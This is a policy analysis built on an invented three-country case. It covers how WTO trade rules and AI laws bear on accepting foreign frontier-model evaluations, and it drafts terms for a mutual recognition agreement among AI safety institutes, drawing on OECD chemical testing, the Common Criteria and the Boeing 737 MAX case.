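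C should ask for a full seat in the group where A's and B's institutes design their joint tests. If a test ignored C's languages or older hospital software, an observer might notice, but a member could write the missing tasks. C would need to fund at least one specialist for several years, and it could share the cost and the seat with neighbouring countries that have similar problems. A and B should help pay, because otherwise the seat might go to whoever C's developer was willing to sponsor.

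A vote becomes important if A and B turn their thresholds into a common rule that C must also adopt, or start listing countries that do not meet it. C should then insist on taking part before the others fix the criteria, and on decisions by a two-thirds vote instead of unanimity. C would sometimes lose, but A and B would need support from some of the other members, and C could look for allies among countries whose firms also build on foreign models. If A and B would admit C only after it adopted the existing rules, as ICH did with its three guidelines, C should ask for an early date for members to reopen those rules.

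If B will grant only one of these requests at first, C should choose the right to comment, with a duty on B to answer. This takes few resources and is open to C's hospitals as well as its firms, and C could use B's written replies as evidence in later requests. After two years, C could list the changes it sought for its developer, its other firms and the people exposed to harm, and check for each group which changes appear in B's rule. If B answered every comment but changed nothing, even where C's evidence was good, C should put less effort into comments and press for a right to review.

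## What trade law and existing AI laws allow

State C may already be entitled to a chance to comment. If A, B and C all belong to the WTO, which has 166 members, B owes C certain duties when it writes rules for products. Those duties are stronger for goods than for services.

### Whether a frontier model is a good or a service

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory product rules, voluntary standards and conformity assessment, but only for goods. Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Members have disagreed since the 1990s about which agreement governs things people buy over the internet. In the early debates, the EU held that anything delivered electronically is a service, while the United States suggested that the goods rules might open markets further. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key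 focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members are still debating how the existing rules apply to digital trade.

*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a discussion paper for parliamentarians, sorts AI under trade law by how it reaches the buyer. The goods agreement is relevant to AI inside physical products and to software that regulators check as part of a product, while the services agreement is relevant to cloud-based analysis and other work that suppliers deliver online. On this view, a frontier model that customers use over the internet is part of a service. A 2005 WTO ruling on online gambling supports this view, since the panel held that a promise to open a services market normally includes supply over the internet.

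Downloadable model weights are harder to classify as goods or services. The buyer keeps a copy, as with boxed software, but no physical object crosses the border. One rule can also fall under both the goods agreement (GATT) and the services agreement (GATS), as the WTO's Appellate Body accepted in a 1997 dispute about bananas.

| How the model reaches buyers in B | Agreement that probably applies | Main doubt |
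|---|---|---|
| Online service | Services | Whether B has promised to open this market |
| Inside a physical product, such as a medical device | Technical barriers | Whether B's rule concerns the product or the developer's conduct |
| Downloaded weights | Disputed | Whether something with no physical form can be a good |

*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) found that governments often notify AI rules under the goods agreement without settling whether AI is a good. The EU filed its draft AI Act under "information technology", while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI applications under electrical machinery. Governments facing complaints used to object more to the use of the goods agreement. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) recounts that in 2003 South Korea argued that its standard for a wireless internet platform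 belonged under the services agreement. The EU made no such objection when China complained about the AI Act. A WTO panel could still decide that the goods agreement does not apply.

The rule must also be a technical regulation, which under WTO case law means that it applies to an identifiable product, lays down that product's characteristics, and is mandatory. B's hypothetical ban on models that solve 60% or more of a set of hacking tasks would probably qualify if the model counts as a good. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework might not, because it regulates what the company does. Rules about how a company makes a product count only if they are closely enough connected to the product's characteristics, and the Appellate Body has declined to say exactly how close that connection must be.

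C would usually prefer the goods agreement, because many services obligations apply only where a government has chosen to accept them. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) found that only 20% of members had made full commitments to open the services sectors that use AI most, and another 23% had made partial commitments. Where B has made no commitment, it can limit foreign suppliers' access to its market, but it must still generally treat suppliers from different WTO members alike.

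### Duties when B regulates goods

Under the agreement on technical barriers, B may not treat C's products worse than similar products from A or from its own firms. B's rule also may not restrict trade more than is needed to achieve a legitimate aim, given the risks of not achieving it. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021) explains four further duties that directly affect AI testing.

B must base its rule on any relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for B's aim. If the rule is in accordance with the standard and pursues an aim the agreement lists, such as safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Under a panel ruling on Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, B would have to show that it met these conditions. A complainant can still try to rebut the presumption.

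B must also give "positive consideration" to accepting C's different rule as equivalent, but it may refuse. B has a firmer duty on test results. It must accept C's results whenever possible, even if C's procedures differ, provided it is satisfied that those procedures give the same assurance as its own. B may first ask to consult C on whether C's laboratory is competent and will remain so, and accreditation is one way to show this. If C's laboratory had run A's and B's harmless hacking tasks and got matching scores, B would find it harder to justify repeating the tests. Such disagreements are common. In the decade before 2021, around half of the concerns that members raised in the agreement's committee involved conformity assessment.

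Finally, B must notify other members of a draft rule that could significantly affect trade if no international standard exists or the draft departs from one. It must do this while the draft can still be changed, supply the text on request, allow reasonable time for written comments, and take them into account. The committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. In an emergency, B can act first and take comments afterwards. The agreement also covers rules made by states and provinces, so the United States should notify other members of a Californian rule that meets these conditions.

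If B's rule concerns goods, C therefore already has much of the right to comment that it would ask B for, but no right to a published answer. The services agreement offers less, since members' basic duty is to report important new laws at least once a year, after adopting them. About 70 members, including the EU, the United States and China, have accepted further rules on publishing drafts and inviting comments where practicable, but only for services they have agreed to open.

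### Joining another country's recognition deal

Suppose A and B agree to accept each other's licensed evaluators. Testing is a service, so Article VII of the services agreement would apply. It allows a government to recognise qualifications, licences or certificates from some countries and not others. But A and B would have to give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate either entry into their deal or a comparable deal, which could help C.

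They must also tell the WTO's services council about the talks as early as possible, so that others can express interest before substantive negotiations begin. If B recognised A's evaluators on its own, without an agreement, it would have to let C show that C's evaluators deserved the same treatment. In either case, B may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or to disguise a trade restriction.

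Article VII gives C a right to negotiate but not a right to join, so A and B can turn C down if its evaluators are not good enough. The article covers only the authorisation, licensing and certification of service suppliers. It clearly fits a deal about evaluators, and would probably fit one about licences for companies that offer AI services. If A and B recognised test results for particular models instead, they could argue that the article did not apply. The goods agreement has a weaker provision for such deals. The parties must give notice of the deal, but are only encouraged to hold talks with outsiders who ask to take part.

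### When a standard counts as international

B's duty to use international standards matters most if C can tell which standards are international. The food safety agreement names the bodies whose standards count as international. The agreement on technical barriers doesn't name any, but in 2000 its committee adopted six principles for bodies that write international standards.

The principle of openness later gained legal weight in a dispute over tuna, US–Tuna II. In its 2012 ruling, the Appellate Body treated the committee's decision as an agreement among members about how to read the treaty. Mexico had argued that the United States should have based its rules for "dolphin-safe" labels on the definition in a regional conservation agreement. The Appellate Body held that this definition was not an international standard, because other countries could join the regional agreement only if the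 existing parties invited them. Mexico had not shown that an invitation followed automatically once a country expressed interest, which would have made it a formality.

The International Network does not set standards now, but the table shows how one written by its ten members would probably fare.

| Principle | What it asks of the body | A standard written by the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish drafts and allow time for written comments | Could comply if it consulted outsiders before finishing the text |
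| Openness | Let relevant bodies from every WTO member join and take part at every stage | Would fail unless the Network admitted any interested member |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no country or supplier, and try to reconcile all views | Doubtful, since most countries would have no part in the consensus |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Meet real regulatory needs and keep up with the science | Probably strong, because the members run these tests themselves |
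| Coherence | Avoid duplicating other international bodies' work | Would need to coordinate with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part | Weak, with Kenya as the only African member |

B could still use the Network's standard, but the failure on openness would probably be enough to deny B the presumption that its rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. C would probably have no duty to base its own rules on the standard either.

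The members could solve this by sending their text to SC 42, whose parent organisations are open to national standards bodies from around the world. But Da Fonseca Azevedo points out that Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have limited representation on SC 42. A standard could therefore satisfy the ruling on tuna even if few poorer countries had helped to write it.

### How far security exceptions reach

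The rules on goods and on services both let a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as when supplying armed forces or during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each government decides for itself whether an exception applies.

WTO panels have held that they can review a government's claim that security justifies a trade restriction. In a 2019 case about Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, the panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, and left Russia considerable freedom to judge what was necessary, as long as Russia acted in good faith and its measures were plausibly connected to the emergency. In 2022, panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium because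 they found no emergency comparable in gravity to war. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, so those rulings never took effect.

On this reasoning, a general worry that foreigners might misuse a model would probably not be enough to justify controls on AI goods. A government could make a better case for controls on a model that a hostile army was about to use. But if A cut off an online service, as the United States did in June 2026, it might not need an exception. WTO law generally forbids bans on exporting goods, but the services agreement has no equivalent rule. It mainly protects companies that want to sell in a foreign market, while C's 2,000 firms want to buy from one.

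Benifei warns that if security restrictions become broad, frequent and open-ended, other countries will respond in kind. He thinks the WTO is unlikely to adopt a general rule on export controls soon, and suggests using its regular reviews of members' trade policies to ask whether controls are targeted, proportionate and limited in time. C could raise A's cutoff in these reviews without having to prove that A broke a rule.

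Secret testing has stronger protection. Neither agreement requires a government to reveal information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. B could therefore withhold dangerous test tasks from C. B could not lawfully use that secrecy to hold C's model to a stricter limit than A's, but C would struggle to prove that B had done so.

The agreement on technical barriers to trade still applies to a product rule made for national security. In 2010, India claimed that national security exempted its telecoms rules, and the United States replied that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a regulation. B would still have to show that its rule was no more restrictive than necessary. Lachmann finds, though, that national security has informally become close to an exception in committee discussions, and that governments invoking it engage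 little with complaints.

### What AI laws accept from other countries

B's own AI law could also let it accept foreign assessments. The EU AI Act allows this for what it calls high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. Some of these systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has designated to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, which gives the text in force since July 2026, a foreign organisation may do a notified body's work if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation either meets the EU's requirements for such bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

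A laboratory in a country that has an agreement with the EU could examine a developer's quality controls and technical documents and issue a certificate that is valid in the EU. It would apply the EU's requirements, not its home country's. Even an excellent laboratory could not issue these certificates if its country had no agreement.

The Act's introductory text supports making it easier to recognise assessment results wherever the assessor is based, in line with the agreement on technical barriers to trade, as the European Commission's *Recital 127* page shows. Under the recital, the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The EU already has agreements on conformity assessment with countries such as Japan and Australia, but they cover only listed sectors such as telecoms equipment. The EU does not appear to have concluded one for the AI Act.

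Even with an agreement, Article 39 would do little for frontier developers. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, under which developers carry out the required evaluations and the Commission supervises them. No notified body certifies these models, so a foreign organisation would have no certification to take over. If the EU were B, Article 39 could help some of C's 300 firms, such as one that put A's model into a medical device, but not C's frontier developer.

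That developer could also submit evaluations from a laboratory in C to the Commission. A developer that does not follow the EU's code of practice may show the Commission that it meets its duties under the AI Act by other adequate means, although the code has no clause that treats compliance with a foreign law as compliance with the Act. The Commission would decide whether the evaluations were good enough. This needs no treaty, but accepting them for one model would not oblige the Commission to accept the laboratory's next report.

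California's frontier AI law lets a state office designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then comply by following those rules. This provision does not cover foreign rules or model evaluations. Large developers must also explain how they use national and international standards in their safety frameworks, which gives a good international test method some influence, but using that method does not replace compliance with the law. New York and Illinois have separate statutes, so a developer that complied with California's law would still have to check what each of those states accepts.

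### What notices and complaints have achieved

Governments use the notice procedure heavily for digital products. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimated that by July 2024 they had notified about 500 measures, on subjects from connected devices to AI, and had raised 51 trade concerns about them. A trade concern is a complaint one government makes in a WTO committee about another's rule, without starting a legal case. Lachmann, using a somewhat different definition, counted 47 trade concerns by the summer of 2025, 25 of them from 2020 or later.

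The number of trade concerns specifically about AI is less certain. According to eTrade for all's *AI to boost trade by nearly 40% by 2040*, the WTO reported in September 2025 that 80 trade concerns had focused on AI. That exceeds both counts for digital products in general, so the WTO probably used a broader definition or included more committees. Members also raise concerns in the services council. Third World Network reports that in 2026 the council reviewed complaints about two draft EU acts and Indian measures on mobile apps.

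The best-documented AI case is the EU AI Act. The EU notified its draft in November 2021, and China raised eight points the following March. China wanted the Act to define AI more narrowly and not to let authorities demand source code. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's and that authorities would need to give reasons before seeing any code. China later dropped its request for a narrower definition, and the final Act kept a broad one. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its position to others without adopting their suggestions.

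Legislators also added the chapter on general-purpose models after the 2021 draft, so C could not have used that notice to comment on the duties that now matter most to its frontier developer. The committee recommends a new comment period after a substantial revision, and C should watch for one whenever B changes a draft.

Governments can complain for years without much result. Between 2017 and November 2025, they raised China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times, often repeating earlier statements. Pressure may have had more effect on India, which repeatedly postponed telecoms rules that other governments challenged 30 times. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one of the 47 concerns, while smaller developing countries hardly took part. Raising a concern costs far less than a legal case, so C could still use the procedure, preferably with other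 countries whose firms face the same rule.

### A legal test for State C

C's lawyers could work through these questions in order:

1. Did B restrict sales in its market, or did A cut off supply? If A cut off an online service, C probably has no strong WTO claim and should negotiate.
2. Does B's rule cover a good? If so, C can use the agreement on technical barriers. For an online service, it should look up what B has promised under the services agreement.
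3. Does the rule set a mandatory requirement for the product itself? A 60% limit on a hacking test probably does. A duty to publish a company policy probably does not.
4. Did B notify the draft and allow time for comments? If it had to and did not, C can complain about that without having to show that the rule is a bad one.
5. Does B treat C's product worse than a similar one from A or B? This would be C's strongest claim if B blocked C's model for scoring 65% and admitted a similar model from A with the same score.
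6. Has B refused test results from C that give the same assurance as its own? C should bring its laboratory's accreditation and any matching scores.
7. Have A and B opened talks on recognising each other's evaluators? C should ask in writing to join before the substantive negotiations begin, and cite Article VII.
8. Does B rely on a security exception? C should ask which circumstance B has in mind, and how the restriction relates to it.
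9. Could C enforce a ruling? Mail & Guardian reports 25 appeals to the Appellate Body since it stopped working, each of which can leave a ruling without effect. C's prospects would be better if both it and B had joined the interim appeal arrangement that the EU, China and Japan use. The United States has not joined.

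## Drafting and maintaining a recognition agreement

Joining an agreement would help State C more than winning a ruling it cannot enforce. In the invented case, A and B can start writing such an agreement because their institutes' hacking scores now nearly match. The two governments have to settle exactly what B will accept, and what happens when a model changes, a test leaks or one side loses confidence in the other.

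### What AI institutes have agreed so far

No published agreement obliges one government to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. Several institutes have signed partnerships that could lead to one.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will exchange evaluation methods regularly and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also develop "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of good security practices, but they promise only to explore coordinated evaluations. The text does not require Britain to accept the results of tests by Canada's institute.

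The other partnerships are similar. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), announced a pact with Australia in May. The Australian Government says the two countries aim to share information and do joint research. Australia's memorandum with Canada covers much the same activities. In 2024 the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test of a public model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. They later tested a model together before its release, but neither institute had to rely on work it had not seen.

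*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results, with consistent accreditation and separate risk thresholds. The proposal takes up only a few cells of a table, so the two bodies would have to work out nearly every clause themselves. They would also have to deal with their different roles. The AI Office is a regulator, while AISI depends on information from companies, which may share less if they expect a regulator to see all of it.

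### What B would accept

A could send B its institute's test report, its estimate of the risk, or its decision to release the model. B's choice among them can change which models reach its market. The table reuses the two governments' earlier figures. A expects 0.2 extra cyberattacks a year for each percentage point a model scores above 50%, and it allows models that score below 75%. B expects 0.3 extra attacks per point and accepts up to three a year.

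| What B accepts from A (invented case) | A model that scores 63% | A model that scores 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | B expects 3.9 attacks and blocks it | B expects 5.1 attacks and blocks it |
| Risk estimate | B uses A's figure of 2.6 and admits it | B uses A's figure of 3.4 and blocks it |
| Release decision | B admits it | B admits it |

Since A's risk estimate may be right for A and wrong for B, B should accept only the test report.

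OECD members made this choice for chemicals. Under the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), a member must accept safety data from another member's laboratory if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its rules on good practice. Each government still decides what data to ask for and how to interpret it. A French regulator could accept an American study and still restrict a chemical that the United States allows. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now take part, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

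The OECD case study *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme saves a net €309 million or so a year. Almost all of the savings come from tests that companies do not have to repeat, and about two thirds come from pesticides, where testing one new active ingredient costs around €21.5 million. The estimate relies on industry surveys, which led the OECD to assume that without the programme governments would reject 35% of foreign data on new pesticides and 30% on industrial chemicals. Companies that like the system may have guessed high, but the estimate also leaves out medicines and the cost of delayed sales.

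A and B should expect to save less on each test than pesticide regulators do, because a developer may replace a frontier model within months. A pesticide remains the same substance, so regulators can use one study for many years.

### Which models and tests to cover

Governments that recognise each other's security certificates for IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards, first agreed to accept a broad range of certificates and later narrowed it. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a laboratory examines a product at one of seven assurance levels. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. From 2000 the members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. But evaluations at the higher levels were slow and expensive, and it was hard to tell whether two countries' laboratories had done equivalent work.

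In 2014 the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) cut general recognition to level 2. According to the Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they still recognise evaluations up to level 4 that follow a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements and test activities that an international technical group has written for one type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, confirms that a more thorough evaluation counts abroad only up to the limit. For example, the Netherlands certified a Fox-IT device at level 7 in 2023, but other members have to recognise the certificate only up to level 2.

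A and B could recognise every test that A's law requires, every test of a certain kind, or only the tests they list in an annex. The history of the Common Criteria supports listing the tests. They could start with their 300 hacking tasks and one chemistry benchmark, and add uplift studies, safeguard tests and propensity tests once they have a shared method for each.

A and B need an easy way to change the annex. The OECD has over 160 test methods and has revised the collection almost every year. In 2018 its governing council let the chemicals committee make these revisions itself. A and B could similarly let their institutes amend the annex every three months, while any change to the duty to accept results would still need both governments' consent.

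The agreement should cover any model that an approved laboratory has tested, wherever the developer is based, so that C's developer can use the agreement too. It also has to identify each model exactly. A file hash is enough to identify downloadable weights. For an online service, the developer should certify which version the institute tested and tell both governments when it replaces that version.

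### Who may evaluate and who checks them

A's institute ran the hacking test itself, but A may soon want private laboratories to share the work. B would then need a reason to trust laboratories it has never visited.

Under the OECD system, each country has an authority that inspects its laboratories. A 1989 act limited the duty to accept data to countries with such an authority, according to the Government of Canada. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each authority every ten years, which is far cheaper than having every country inspect every laboratory. Laboratory inspections cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work. A named study director approves the plan, and the laboratory must distinguish intended changes to the plan from accidental departures. If someone in A's institute raised a model's token limit halfway through a test, B would know under a similar rule whether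 the change was deliberate.

The mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States, which took effect in December 1998, covered six sectors, and its results differed greatly between them. It worked well for telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other). European laboratories could certify that a product met American rules, and American laboratories could do the same for European rules. The requirements were written down and measurable, and the US telecoms regulator was already letting private bodies certify equipment. The agreement failed for electrical safety because the US workplace safety agency kept its own procedure for approving laboratories, and the EU later suspended that part.

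The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about two decades to accept EU countries' inspections of medicine factories. Its agreement with the EU allowed three years to decide whether each country's inspectors were as good as its own, but the FDA had not finished when that period ended in 2001. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer powers to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 FDA staff observed Europe's audits of its own inspectorates. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017. That November the FDA began relying on inspectors from eight EU countries, and by July 2019 it had accepted all 28. Each side still decides which medicines to approve and may inspect factories in the other's territory.

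Automated hacking tasks resemble telecoms tests, because software can grade them. Grading a model's chemistry advice is more like inspecting a factory, because it depends on an expert's judgement. A and B should therefore set different deadlines for accepting each other's results on the two kinds of test. They could accept hacking results within months, while chemists from each institute spend a year or more observing how the other's chemists grade.

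A and B could accept evaluations from their two institutes only, from any laboratory that either government designates, or from any laboratory that a recognised accreditation body approves. Starting with the two institutes is safest, but it makes both governments dependent on small teams. They could add a private laboratory once it has matched the institutes' scores on the harmless tasks and staff from both countries have watched it work. Every report should state who paid for the test and which parts the developer carried out.

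### What to share and what to keep secret

An AI test becomes less useful once developers can train on its tasks, whereas a chemical's toxicity stays the same after its maker reads the test method. A transcript of a successful attack on an AI system also shows readers how to repeat it.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) classifies the British and American institutes' information by whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security, and by whether the information is sensitive or proprietary. It recommends that the institutes share information with the whole International Network by default if the answer to both is clearly no. Otherwise they should decide case by case or withhold it, although they might still give some of it to a trusted ally. The table lists this advice alongside terms that A and B could adopt.

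| Information | Thurnherr's advice on sharing with the Network | Possible term for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, test software, definitions of incidents | Share by default | Publish it |
| Test results, after the model's release | Decide case by case | Publish the score and the conditions of the test; exchange the full report |
| Detailed methods for bringing out dangerous abilities | Decide case by case | Let a few cleared staff from B read them at A's institute |
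| Test results, before the model's release | Withhold for now | Give them to B in confidence |
| Model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold for now | Leave them out |

Pre-release test results are the hardest case. Thurnherr would withhold them from the Network because a leak could help a developer's competitors and damage the developer's trust in the institute. But if A sent B its report only after the release, B would have to repeat the test, keep its users waiting, or let them use a model it had not checked.

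A bilateral channel could solve this, provided A's institute obtains the developer's consent before testing. The US testing framework might not allow an American institute to offer such a channel. The FDA and European regulators had a similar problem with trade secrets in inspection reports. They signed a confidentiality commitment in August 2017, just over two months before they began relying on each other's inspections.

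Thurnherr expects this advice to need frequent revision. If governments gained the power to demand information from developers, for instance, the institutes would have less reason to worry about losing developers' goodwill.

The secrecy clause should also cover less obvious leaks. When an institute tests an online service, it sends its tasks to the developer's computers, so the testing contract should forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them. B's freedom of information law might force B to release a document that A supplied in confidence, and A needs to know this before supplying it. If tasks do leak, both institutes should stop using them and mark any later score that relied on them.

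C would see only the published material, with one possible exception. A and B could promise C that if a test reveals an urgent danger to hospitals or power companies elsewhere, they will warn the governments concerned, leaving out the details an attacker could use.

### When B may test again

An agreement that let B repeat every test would save no money, but one that barred all repeats would give A's institute less reason to be careful, and both countries could share the same mistake for years. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" for this reason.

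B could reserve the right to repeat a test for a stated reason, such as a new jailbreak or a report of real harm. It could also check a random sample without giving a reason. Suppose B can rerun 60 of the 300 tasks in one in five of A's reports. After the two institutes matched their settings, their results still differed on 26 of the 300 tasks. If those differences are random, B's total on 60 tasks would differ from A's by six or more only about 2% of the time. The agreement could therefore require a full rerun when the totals differ by six or more.

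A check this small will often miss a faulty method. If A's method inflated scores by nine points, as large as the difference the institutes first found, B would see a gap of six or more only about half the time. B should therefore combine the results of its checks over a year, because chance differences would roughly cancel out while a faulty method would keep shifting the results in the same direction.

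Retesting can also become a trade barrier. If B always chose models from C for its spot checks, C's developer would bear costs that its competitors avoided. B should choose which reports to check at random and publish how many it checked from each country.

B also needs access to the model. It can download open weights, but for an online service the developer has to cooperate. A could agree to test the model only if the developer gives B access for its checks.

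### When a model or a test changes

Since June 2019, Common Criteria certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless someone extends them. AI changes too quickly for a five-year period. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before December 2026. A and B need a much shorter period, such as six months, and a rule for models that change before that period ends.

A and B could decide whether a test result still applies after an update by looking at what the developer has done. A new price or screen layout would leave the result standing. Retraining the model, giving it new tools or letting it work for much longer would require a full test. For anything in between, A's institute could rerun the 300 tasks and keep the old report in force if the score had moved by no more than three points. Developers would put off useful repairs to avoid new tests if every update cancelled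 the result, and they could make large changes under an old name if only a new model name cancelled it.

Small changes can add up, though. If a model scores 52% and then receives five updates that each add two points, every update passes, but the model ends up at 62%, above B's threshold of 60%. The institute should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full test, not the one just before it. The cumulative change is also easier to measure, because with 300 tasks, random variation can hide a change of two points but not ten.

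A result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because evaluators find better ways to bring out its abilities, as AISI did when it raised its token limits. If either institute finds such an improvement, it should tell the other, and both should identify which existing reports it affects. Those reports would still accurately record what the institute did, but B could no longer treat them as a guide to the most the model can do.

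### How to settle disputes

A and B may disagree about whether a test report is sound, or about whether B should have blocked the model. The agreement should send only disagreements about the report to experts. B kept its own threshold when it agreed to accept A's tests, so A should raise objections to that threshold through diplomacy or trade law.

The governments could handle disagreements about a report through discussion alone, advice from a panel, or binding arbitration. Discussion takes little effort but lets either side stall. Arbitration would probably take longer than the model stays on the market. A small technical panel fits the problem better. Each side would name one expert, and the two would choose a third from an institute that did not help design the test. The panel would have 30 days to read the logs, regrade a sample of transcripts without knowing which institute produced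 them, and publish a finding with the dangerous details removed. B could keep its restriction in force during that time.

Developers will often notice a problem before governments do. The OECD encourages companies to report any country that rejects a valid study, and gives them a protected website where they can describe inconsistent practice by inspectors. A and B should accept complaints from any developer whose model falls under the agreement, including developers in C.

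### How to suspend recognition

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating many of the checks to Boeing employees. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, validated the certificate the same month, and a 2011 agreement between the EU and the United States let it do so without repeating all of the FAA's work. New software on the aircraft, called MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed after it did so, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

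China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. That day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Most other countries grounded it before the FAA changed its position.

| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
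| United States | 13 March 2019, hours after Canada | November 2020 |

In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently how Boeing proposed to check it. EASA had in effect relied on Boeing without being able to see how much. EASA and Canada later carried out their own reviews and flight tests rather than rely on the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX fly again. Both let pilots switch off a distracting false alarm in flight, a step the FAA did not adopt.

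B should therefore be able to suspend recognition at once, without A's consent, and to decide for itself when to resume. In return, it should give A its reasons within a week and review the suspension every 90 days. A should tell B quickly about any incident that casts doubt on a report. A cyberattack will rarely be as visible as a plane crash, and B may not know that a model was involved unless A or the developer reports it.

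A suspension should be no wider than the problem. B could stop relying on one report, one laboratory, one type of test or the whole agreement. The EU and the United States put each sector in a separate annex, so telecoms laboratories could carry on when the electrical safety annex failed. The agreement should also treat suspending recognition and blocking a model as separate decisions. If B loses confidence in a laboratory, it should normally keep the models that laboratory tested available while B's own institute checks them. Otherwise, the 300 firms in C that sell products in B could lose those sales because of a mistake at a laboratory they had no dealings with. B could still block a model immediately if it had evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

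### How C could join

C does not need its own testing institute to benefit. The Common Criteria arrangement has 18 members that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them. The second group includes Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Britain, which stopped issuing certificates in 2019. A company from an accepting country can use a laboratory in another country. Tresorit, a Hungarian software firm, obtained its certificate in Italy. C's developer could similarly have its model tested in A or B.

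Issuing certificates brings more influence. India has issued them since 2013, and in 2026 it took the chair of the board that develops the Common Criteria (Onmanorama, *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)*, 2026). If C wants its own laboratory's results to count abroad, the OECD's procedure for non-members is a useful model. A country begins as a provisional member, attends the working group and its training courses, and observes inspections abroad. Three experts then visit to evaluate its inspection programme. If they and the working group are satisfied, the OECD can invite the country to become a full member, and the other members must then accept its data on the types of product its programme covers. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have completed this process.

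Provisional membership puts C at a disadvantage because C must accept the other members' data immediately, while they need not accept C's. If A and B delayed their visit, this could last for years. C should ask for a deadline for the visit, and for written reasons if its laboratory fails. It could also apply for one type of test at a time, starting with the harmless hacking tasks, which it can practise on before the visit.

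A and B should write these terms into the first draft, because a government that joins after the annexes are complete has little left to influence. In any case, A and B may have to notify the WTO of their talks and give C a chance to negotiate.

### A term sheet for A and B

The term sheet below is for the invented case. The figures in it are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Terms between A and B | Terms for C |
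|---|---|---|
| What each side accepts | The other's test reports, as if its own institute had written them. Each keeps its own risk estimates, thresholds and release decisions. | The same |
| Models and tests | Any developer's model. Only tests in the annex, starting with the 300 hacking tasks; a chemistry benchmark follows once graders agree. | May propose tests from the day it applies |
| Evaluators | The two institutes, then private laboratories that match their scores and pass a joint visit. Each side inspects the other's system every two years. | May accept reports without having a laboratory. A and B visit C's laboratory within 12 months of a request and give written reasons if it fails. |
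| Sharing and secrecy | Publish scores and test conditions after release. Exchange full reports in confidence before release. Cleared staff read dangerous material on site. | Receives the public material and urgent warnings at once, and confidential reports after agreeing to the same secrecy rules |
| Retesting | A random 60 tasks from one report in five, or any test for a stated reason. A gap of six tasks triggers a full rerun. | Its developer faces the same odds of a check as A's |
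| Changes | A report lasts six months. Retraining or new tools end it sooner. The institute compares small updates with the last fully tested version. | The same |
| Incidents | Each side reports any incident that casts doubt on a result within 72 hours. | Receives the same notice if its firms or hospitals are at risk |
| Disputes | Three experts rule on the soundness of a report within 30 days. They do not review thresholds. | Its government and developer may file complaints |
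| Suspension | Either side may suspend at once, gives reasons within seven days and reviews the decision every 90 days. Models already in use stay available unless there is evidence of danger. | May suspend for itself once it has joined |
| Revision | The institutes update the annex every three months. The governments review the whole agreement after two years. | Observer until its laboratory passes, then an equal say over the annex |

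## Comparing the institutions proposed to run the system

A and B could run their agreement with just two institutes and a regular meeting. Ten governments that wanted the same terms would need 45 agreements if each pair signed its own, and State C would have to apply separately to each one it wanted to join. With a shared institution, the ten could keep one list of approved tests and send one team to visit C's laboratory.

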